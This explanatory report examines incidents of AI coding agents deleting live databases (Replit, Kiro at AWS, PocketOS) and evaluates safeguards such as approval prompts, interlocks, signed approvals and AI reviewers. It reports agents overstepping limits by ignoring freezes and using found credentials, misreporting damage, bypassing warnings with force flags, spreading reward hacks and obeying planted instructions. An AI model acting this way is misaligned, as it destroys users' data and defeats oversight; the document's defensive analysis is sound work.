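People deleted live databases by mistake long before agents did. GitLab, which hosts software projects, kept its main database on a server called db1 and a standby copy on db2. On the evening of 31 January 2017, heavy load made the standby fall so far behind that it could no longer catch up. Engineers had to empty its data directory and copy everything again from db1.

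According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), an engineer then emptied the directory on the standby, as planned, but the copying program hung without a useful message. At about 23:30 an engineer wondered whether the failed attempts had left files behind, and decided to empty the directory again. The engineer ran the command on the main server, believing it was the standby, and stopped it a second or two after noticing the mistake. It had already deleted about 300 gigabytes.

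The engineer's wrong-target error was a mistake rather than a slip. GitLab describes no step requiring anyone to confirm the server first. An "are you sure?" prompt would probably not have helped, because the engineer was sure the server was the right one. The server names differed by one digit, and the same command had been correct on the other server earlier that night.

GitLab had several kinds of backup, but most failed. The nightly backup program was too old for the database and had been stopping with an error. The mail system rejected its warning emails, so nobody knew the backups were failing. Staff had not turned on the cloud provider's disk snapshots for the database servers because they assumed the other backups were enough. Sagan warned about this kind of reliance on other safeguards.

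An engineer had happened to copy the database for a test about six hours before the deletion, and GitLab restored the site from that copy. Moving the data back over slow disks took around 18 hours. The company permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Afterwards GitLab planned to make the command line show more clearly which server an engineer was using, and to test its backups automatically. It chose not to concentrate on blocking dangerous commands, because it reasoned that a safer delete command would protect only against misuse of that command and not against a corrupted disk.

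### A freeze in words at Replit

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds and runs applications from written requests. Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, along with records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

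Lemkin had in effect asked for an approval prompt, but it was up to the agent to produce one. The freeze seems to have existed only as text in the model's input. The agent's credential still allowed it to delete the database, so nothing outside the model prevented the deletion. An interlock would have withdrawn that permission during the freeze.

The agent then wrote that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the data. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the database. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described rollback as covering database changes. A user who believes a false claim like this could stop trying to recover the data and lose it permanently.

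When asked to explain the deletion, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", and news reports repeated the word widely. The word is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation from the conversation so far. Nobody has shown that this explanation matched whatever led to the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that an agent working in development had deleted data from production, the live system that customers use, and that this should never have been possible. Replit began automatically separating the development and production databases and started work on a mode in which the agent could only plan.

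### Kiro and the AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had an outage of Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China.

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a customer-facing AWS system. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and service was interrupted for 13 hours. AWS gave Kiro the same permissions as the engineer using it. The engineer did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

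Amazon denied that AI was at fault. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon as saying that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

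The newspaper's sources also described a second outage involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference disappeared before staff were due to meet to discuss the incidents. Those documents covered a wider group of incidents, so they do not establish what happened to Cost Explorer.

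Amazon and the newspaper's sources disagree more about how to describe the December events than about what happened. Amazon has not denied that Kiro made the changes, but it called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. Excessive permissions matter more when an agent chooses how to do a task. They would have let a person delete the environment too, as Amazon says, but an engineer who wanted a small repair would probably not have considered deleting everything, so the extra permissions might never have mattered.

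It is still unclear whether Kiro displayed an approval prompt. The engineer may have turned prompts off or approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which makes it more likely that prompts were off. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

### PocketOS loses its database and backups

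PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, the company was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, as an agent in its staging environment, a test copy of the live system. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, describes how the agent encountered a mismatched credential and tried to fix the problem by deleting a database volume.

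The agent needed a token to do so, a digital key to the systems of Railway, which hosted the database. It found one in an unrelated file. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request, and nine seconds later the live database was gone. The backups were attached to the same volume, so they were deleted too. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old.

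Railway had a safeguard against accidental deletion only on its website, where customers had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway had built that route for automated scripts, whose actions programmers had decided in advance, but the agent used it for a deletion that nobody had planned.

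Crane writes that every Railway token effectively had unlimited permissions. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying that Railway offered narrower tokens, including some limited to a single project, but concedes that customers could not easily tell which to choose.

PocketOS also had written rules for the agent, and Crane says it ignored them. The rule the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not mention databases, so the model had to infer that it also applied to deleting one. A person would probably have understood that deleting a database was worse than the commands the rule prohibited.

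The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. If that is what happened, the agent was mistaken about the target, much like the GitLab engineer.

Crane does not mention an approval prompt in Cursor. If there had been one, it might have shown the request, which contained "volumeDelete" and a long identifier beginning 3d2c42fb. A careful reader might have refused any deletion in a task that did not call for one. But a reader who assumed the volume belonged to the staging environment would have found nothing in the request to correct that belief.

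Railway eventually recovered all the data. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) says the recovery took about an hour and used disaster backups kept on separate storage. But more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still did not know whether recovery was possible. By then, customers had arrived on Saturday morning to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent the day helping the companies reconstruct reservations from payment records and emails. The deletion was therefore irreversible, even though the data came back. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to requests from software as well.

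### What 290 reports show about approval

A larger collection of cases gives a better idea of how often approval fails and why. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The paper classes 158 as incidents with confirmed harm. The rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm.

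User review was a factor in 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking, often because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, a prompt appeared but did not show what the command would do. (Some reports belong to both groups.)

One prompt in the study came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The user had asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex requested permission to run a line of code that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both words. The command was harmless, but a user would have needed some skill and patience to see that.

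Short commands can reveal even less. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever setup.py contains. In another report, an agent tried to delete a file named with a single tilde. On many systems a tilde also stands for the user's home directory, where their own files are kept, and the agent deleted that directory instead. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to notice that the tilde lacked a mark telling the computer to treat it as a file name.

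Turning off a check for one job can leave it off for the next. One Cursor user disabled delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

The study also shows that Replit's broken freeze was not unusual. In 56 reports the model did not follow an explicit instruction, sometimes even though the instruction was in its input. In 28 reports the instruction was no longer in the input because the software had shortened a long conversation to make room. A user who types "change nothing" at the start of a long session can't be sure that the model will still have the instruction hours later.

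Users can't rely on the agent to report the damage either. Where its reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68 per cent of cases and gave a false account in 11 per cent. Some of the loss was permanent in 40 per cent of the cases where the researchers could tell whether it was recoverable.

These figures describe failures that people chose to make public. Like the NTSB's accident records, they can't show how often a second check works. They also can't show that approval fails in 105 of every 290 cases of misuse, because people are more likely to post about dramatic losses than minor ones.

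### How attention declines

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval prompts. The best data on it come from Anthropic, which can see how users of its coding agent, Claude Code, respond to these prompts. Anthropic published the data to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. These rates do not prove that people are careless, because a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 per cent of an agent's commands if 97 per cent of them are harmless.

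Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3 per cent of single commands. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible because plans arrive less often and describe a purpose the user can judge. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, so the gap probably overstates the difference in care.

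Many users arrange to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of those using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule approving some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

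For more direct evidence, Anthropic had a research firm recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that checks each command before it runs, blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not change.

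The testers missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a nuclear plant worker making a routine check without written materials would miss 20 per cent of errors. The comparison is rough because the plant worker was trained and was checking familiar equipment, but it suggests that designers should not assume an approval prompt works as well as an ordinary inspection.

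Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If a company had used both checks and run a command only when both allowed it, it would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than with the classifier alone. The classifier let 116 through. At their overall rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, but they caught six. The commands the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch, so the two checks were not independent.

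### How far to trust Anthropic's test

The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they were not using their own code and could not lose a database by answering wrongly. Paid participants may also want to finish quickly. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, so it is hard to say how much the setting lowered the result.

The decline over a session also has more than one possible explanation. Someone who has answered 50 prompts may be tired of them, or may simply click quickly and so reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation for much of the drop, given how often the pilots Berman watched skipped routine checks.

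Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100 per cent but been useless. In the earlier post, Anthropic found that its version of the classifier at the time wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff, but let through 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Real overreach can be subtler than a planted command that is clearly dangerous.

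Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleted rows in a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those using the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also relied on a language model to grade the harm.

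Even so, the company advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice is consistent with the test if the person reviews a few important commands properly, but it is much less useful for someone who has already answered dozens of prompts that afternoon.

### What developers say they check

Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents at work and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. A third of the 107 said they had become less careful over time.

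The survey recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and they are different people from Anthropic's testers. But the gap between the 47.7 per cent who say they read carefully and the 13.6 per cent who stopped a dangerous command still suggests that many people overestimate how carefully they read. Some may read every word and still not recognise the danger.

In the survey, more than three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 69.2 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's entire C drive, now asks the agent why it wants to delete something and prefers to do it personally. If most developers did this, prompts for deletions would work better than the average prompt. It would help if those prompts were rare, because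 a deletion request after 50 harmless ones is easy to approve out of habit.

Time pressure can override these intentions. One interviewee said they would not read anything with three hours to go before a deadline. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

Refusing a command may also fail to prevent the action the user objected to. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. When a pilot says "wait", the other pilot knows which engine is in question and why. An agent may be told only that one command is forbidden, and can then try another with the same effect.

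Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules beforehand about which consequences to allow. The rules stopped less overreach than either of the other methods. Many participants had set their rules to "ask me", so they were still prompted to decide, and they then approved most of the actions that went too far.

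### Showing the consequence

If a prompt shows only the next command, even an attentive person may not know enough to refuse it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information helps. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A malicious note in a supplier's file leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request is suspicious.

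The researchers gave each of 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt had a short description of the action. The second kind added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third added the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth kind contained the same facts as the log but combined the important ones into a statement of their consequence. For the invoices, the participant read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approving the request would send it to the auditor. The participant still had to decide whether this broke the user's instructions.

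Each participant made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on harmful ones, for 960 in all.

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

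Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Combining those facts into a statement of the consequence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the combined statement reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

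Approvals of harmless requests also fell slightly with each addition, so some of the benefit may have come from people becoming more suspicious in general. However, approvals of harmful ones fell much more.

The combined statement did not help in the most complex cases, where the harm depended on several earlier steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the statement. A single sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files.

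Half the requests in this experiment were harmful, which probably kept participants more alert than a developer who may go weeks without seeing a harmful request. The participants were unpaid, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. The scenarios involved email, shared documents and purchasing, so we can only infer that similar prompts would help prevent database deletions. That inference is reasonable for a case like PocketOS, where the missing fact was that the volume held live customer data.

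The statement must also be correct. It always was in the experiment, but in a separate test the software that works out the consequences detected only 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who had learned to trust the summaries might approve the 13 it missed more readily than with no summary. Similarly, Skitka's students missed more events when an automated aid was supposed to flag them.

Better prompts also take longer to read. A developer who received 200 prompts in a day would spend nearly two hours answering them at 33 seconds each.

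## Which safeguards work for AI agents' destructive commands

A developer who spends half a minute on each request can't review every command an agent issues, so an approval prompt can't be the only safeguard. Aviation and nuclear operations use several others, and each has a rough equivalent in software. But some depend on human traits that agents lack, such as needing a moment to lift a control's cover by hand.

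### Guards that need a separate credential

The usual software guard is a force flag, an extra word such as "--force" that makes a command run despite a warning. Having to type it may make a person hesitate, but a language model only has to generate a few more characters.

Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that when a warning stops an automated run, the error message often names the flag that bypasses it. An agent trying to finish its task then adds that flag. In one case, a request to change a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because a settings file pointed at the live database and the tool didn't check. Madden works for Prisma, which makes database tools, and is promoting its new version, but much of the criticism concerns Prisma's own older software.

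Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a person explicitly consents. If an agent runs through a program Prisma doesn't recognise, Prisma might treat its commands as a person's. Prisma 8 has no command for resetting a database, so an agent has no reset command to force.

Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds a database's credentials from connecting directly and running any command. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it used a token from an unrelated file to send its request straight to Railway.

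A guard against an agent has to require a credential that the agent doesn't have and can't find. AWS's *EC2 Auto Scaling Introduces New Mechanisms for Group Deletion Protection* (2026) describes such a guard for groups of servers that grow and shrink with demand. Deleting a group that still has running servers requires a force option, and administrators can now withhold permission to use it. An agent without that permission could delete an empty group but not one with running servers, even if its command included the force option.

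Many cloud services also offer deletion protection, a setting that blocks every request to delete a database until someone turns the setting off. It protects well against a stray command. But on AWS's database service, the permission that lets an agent resize a database normally also lets it turn off the protection, so the agent could delete the database with two commands instead of one.

### Interlocks that the server enforces

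An interlock suits agents better than a guard because it doesn't depend on the agent being right. AWS's disk service, for example, blocks deletion of a volume while it is attached to a machine. The service relies on its own record of what is attached, so the block holds even if an agent has wrongly inferred that the volume is unused.

However, an agent may be able to change the condition that the interlock checks. A pilot can't take the weight off an aircraft's wheels to free the landing gear lever, but an agent with broad permissions can detach a storage volume and then delete it. A better check would use something the agent can't alter, such as the provider's record of when a program last wrote to the volume.

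In Prisma 8, each database carries a marker showing the current version of its structure, and each planned change includes the version it starts from. If the two don't match, the change doesn't run. Madden lists a wrong connection string, which can send a change to the wrong database, among the errors this check stops. But a test database and a live one can be at the same version, especially just after a release, and then the check would not tell them apart.

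The server should also make the check and the deletion a single step. If it checks for connections at 10:00 and deletes the volume at 10:05, it will miss a program that connects at 10:03.

A volume with no connections may still be needed. A company might open its tax archive once a year, and a standby copy may sit idle until the main database fails. An interlock that checks only for current use can't detect these future needs, so someone has to know about them.

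### One-time approvals for a single command

Some websites make users type a database's name before deleting it. This works fairly well on people because they have to look at the name. An agent already has the name in its input and can copy it, so typing the name doesn't show that the agent checked it.

Sandia's engineers kept the pattern of a unique signal out of any equipment that might send it by accident. Likewise, a code that approves an agent's command has to stay out of the agent's input and out of any file the agent can read.

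One safeguard puts two programs, a gate and an executor, between the agent and the server. The agent sends its proposed command to the gate, which calculates a fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the command changes. A person reviews the command and approves it on their own device, which signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The gate passes the command and the signed approval to the executor, which alone has the credential to delete anything. The executor recalculates the fingerprint from the command it is about to run, and stops if the result differs from the signed fingerprint or if the approval has expired or already been used.

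DevToCash's *Human-in-the-Loop Approval Gates for DevOps AI Agents* (2026) describes a design of this kind for repairing live systems. The approval can't be forged or reused, and the executor will carry out only operations on a fixed list. The article is a practitioner's guide and doesn't test how well people use the design.

The fingerprint has to cover everything that determines what the command does. A name can be reassigned to a different volume, so the fingerprint should include the volume's permanent identifier. If the command runs a script, the fingerprint should also include the script's contents. Otherwise, the agent could get approval for a harmless setup.py and then rewrite it.

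Prisma 8 has a partial safeguard against destructive commands. When an update would destroy data, the tool lists the tables and columns it would remove, and a "-y" option allows only those removals. An older option allowed any data loss. The new one limits the damage, but it doesn't prove that a person agreed, because an agent could add "-y" itself.

Some products require approval for a period of access instead of for each command. This is a much weaker safeguard against an agent, which can send many commands in an hour.

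### Questions that make the approver look

A signed approval proves that someone agreed to a particular command, but not that they understood it. A simple confirmation prompt adds little protection. In 2018, a Hawaii emergency management employee sent a false missile alert after clicking "yes" on one.

On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency began an unannounced drill during the handover from the night shift to the day shift. The supervisor played a recorded message that included the word "exercise" but also the words "this is not a drill". A warning officer believed an attack was under way, chose the live alert and clicked "yes" at the software's confirmation prompt. People across the state received a warning of an incoming missile, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to their phones.

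The Federal Communications Commission based this account partly on a written statement from the officer, whom its investigators could not interview. If the statement is accurate, the officer acted deliberately on a false belief and, like the GitLab engineer, was sure, so the confirmation question could not expose the error.

Other officers who heard the same recording understood it was a drill. Any of them could probably have stopped the alert if the software had required a second person to confirm it. The agency later introduced a two-person rule for drills and real alerts.

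It would be better to ask an agent's approver, "What uses this volume, and what will stop working when it is gone?" The approver should have to find the answer in a source the agent did not write, such as the cloud provider's records, so that merely trusting the agent is not enough to answer. An approver who finds that the orders service wrote to the volume two minutes ago will catch the error.

The gate could show the provider's facts, take the approver's answer, and only then display the agent's explanation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives two reasons for withholding the explanation at first. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Experienced developers also tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although agents can misreport their own behaviour.

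The provider's records are independent only if the agent can't edit them. Many companies label their volumes "test" or "live", and an agent with permission to change labels might have written the label the approver relies on.

### Multi-party approval at the cloud companies

The large cloud companies sell software versions of the two-person rule. They differ in what the second person approves.

In AWS's system, a protected operation waits while a team of approvers considers it. AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers per team, at least two of whom must agree. According to AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, approvers have 24 hours to respond, and silence counts as a rejection. If enough of them agree, AWS carries out the waiting operation itself, so the requester can't substitute another command. Changing the team also requires the team's approval,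 so an administrator can't secretly add an ally.

AWS (2026) now also requires approvers to enter a six-digit code sent to their email, to stop an administrator who can reset an approver's password from voting in that person's place. An agent with access to an approver's mailbox could still read the code.

AWS protects only a few operations with multi-party approval. *What is Multi-party approval?* lists several that control access to isolated backups and some that affect the keys behind payment systems. The list does not include deleting an ordinary volume or database.

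Microsoft's Azure also concentrates on backups. According to Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard*, an administrator must get a temporary role from a colleague before doing something risky, such as deleting backup data or turning off the feature that keeps deleted backups for a time. The colleague controls a separate resource, the Resource Guard. Microsoft states that this safeguard doesn't cover operations on the original data, so an agent could still delete the live database without a second person's approval.

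Google Cloud's Privileged Access Manager is more general. A person or agent asks for a role, such as database administrator, for a limited time. According to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*, the service allows up to two rounds of approval, with up to five approvals in each. Nobody can approve the same request twice, and a single refusal ends the request, according to *Approve or deny grants with Privileged Access Manager*.

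| System | What the second person approves | What follows | Covers deleting a live database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval | One operation from a short list | AWS carries out that operation | No |
| Azure Resource Guard | A temporary role for risky backup operations | The requester can carry out those operations | No |
| Google Cloud Privileged Access Manager | A temporary role | The requester can do anything the role allows | Yes, if nobody has permanent permission to delete |

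Other companies, including the data company Snowflake, have similar products. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval (General availability)* (2026) covers administrative, policy and security settings, including how long data is retained, but does not mention deleting tables. A change needs two approvals by default, but one can come from the person who requested it, according to the blog of Classmethod, a technology company.

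Protecting backups first is reasonable, because staff can usually restore a database from a safe backup, though not always before the loss does harm.

Google's system can cover the deletion itself, but the second person approves the role, not each command. If an agent gets an administrator role for an hour to repair one table and then decides to delete the database, nobody has to approve the deletion. Requesters can ask for narrower roles and fewer resources, which would help if the agent's owner required the agent to do so.

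CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" after the Kiro outage. Amazon blames the outage on a role that was too broad, which a reviewer might notice. But the wording refers to access, so an agent with reviewed access might still delete an environment without anyone reviewing the command. Amazon has not explained what the reviewer sees or whether the review covers individual actions.

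Who provides the second confirmation also matters. A developer who gave the agent its task may share the agent's mistaken belief about the volume, while someone from the team that owns the data is more likely to know what it is for.

### A second AI as the second person

Google Cloud lets companies make an AI agent one of the approvers. An AI reviewer is fast and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, its classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than the human testers did. But a second reviewer adds little if it makes the same errors as the first.

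Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between language models' errors when judging which of two answers is better. A correlation of 0 means that two judges err independently, and 1 means that they always err together. The average was 0.21 in their main group of ten judges, built from five openly available models with two prompt styles each.

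They then converted this average correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges. For n judges with average correlation ρ, that number is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), so ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs. Yet the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

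For two checkers with equal error rates, the correlation between their errors is equivalent to d in Swain and Guttmann's formulas, where "high" dependence means d = 0.5. If two models each err 8 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second will repeat about 60 per cent of the first's errors.

Using a model from another company may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, but also when they were more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different companies had almost the same correlation as three Google models (0.42 against 0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of automated judge.

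Pairing strong models with weaker ones reduced the overlap. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was slightly less accurate than a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok. A company could let any reviewer veto a deletion command instead of counting votes. That would catch more errors but also block more harmless commands.

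These studies involved judging text, and shared errors may be more or less common when models review deletions. A reviewing model could also do better with different evidence from the agent's. If it reads the agent's conversation, it may accept the same false statement that misled the agent. The server's records might contradict that statement.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that malicious instructions planted in a file can work on the reviewing model as well as on the agent. If both models obey them, the review gives no defence against an unauthorised act.

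Agents can also learn bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Agents in a team could see a shared record of each other's work, marked as accepted or rejected.

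In one series, 94 per cent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat later cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer that read the code approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected".

In a deletion system, a correct rejection would still prevent the first deletion, but a rejected attempt left in a shared log may show other agents a method they would not have tried. One wrong approval could do more damage, because later agents may treat it as permission. Vaid found that a warning from an honest agent helped much less once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record: 82 per cent of agents still cheated after the warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label.

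A company can reduce this risk by excluding attempts to bypass a safeguard from any record that agents share. The choice of model matters too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI rival, so good behaviour on one test may not carry over to another. Vaid did not test whether reviewers become more lenient after reading past approvals.

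An AI reviewer also needs the power to refuse. In a Google DeepMind experiment with 100 agents, one agent found a way to make the automatic checker accept false mathematical proofs. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the trick. According to tbreak, a technology site, about 24 per cent of the agents warned others or filed complaints but had no way to stop the cheating.

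A second AI is a useful extra check, especially against obvious dangers late in a long session. But it is a poor substitute for a second person confirming an irreversible command, because it is too likely to share the first model's errors and be misled by the same planted text.

### How many requests a person can review

If people must approve irreversible commands, everything else they approve leaves them less attention for those commands. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off in a simulation and does not study human reviewers.

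Turan wrote 125 agent actions, many deliberately hard to judge, and labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking. A language model and fixed rules gave each action a risk score. Actions above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically.

The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of requests exceeds its capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer reaches this minimum at the 65th request.

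Sending more actions to the reviewer makes the system safer up to a point, because fewer dangerous ones run without review. Sending even more reduces safety, because a tired reviewer approves actions that should be rejected.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
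|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In another simulation, where the reviewer had a capacity of 25, a cautious system sent 88 per cent of the harmless actions for review. After 50 harmless actions, the malicious one had a 40 per cent chance of approval. With a system that sent only 26 per cent for review, that chance stayed at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions.

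These results follow from the assumptions, since assuming that reviewers get worse after a fixed number of requests implies that asking too often can be harmful. Turan acknowledges this and that nobody fitted the shape of the decline to data from real people. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for deciding how many requests a developer should see in a day.

The decline among Anthropic's testers gives the assumption some support, but they started at only about 17 per cent, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100. If real developers resemble those testers, reducing the number of prompts will not be enough. The remaining prompts also need to show the consequence of the command and make the person look at it.

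Asking for approval too rarely is also a problem, because reviewers get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operators get for the moments when they must step in. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training, rotating reviewers and protecting people's skills. A company could also occasionally plant a fake request, as Anthropic did, to see whether its reviewers catch it.

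### Automatic approval of routine commands

Letting routine commands run without human approval saves people's attention. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage the agent can do, and requests approval only when it needs to act outside it. With a setting called Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests. According to OpenAI, the second agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely effect. If it refuses, the main agent must find a substantially safer way or ask the user. Auto-review does not widen the sandbox or give the main agent any new permissions.

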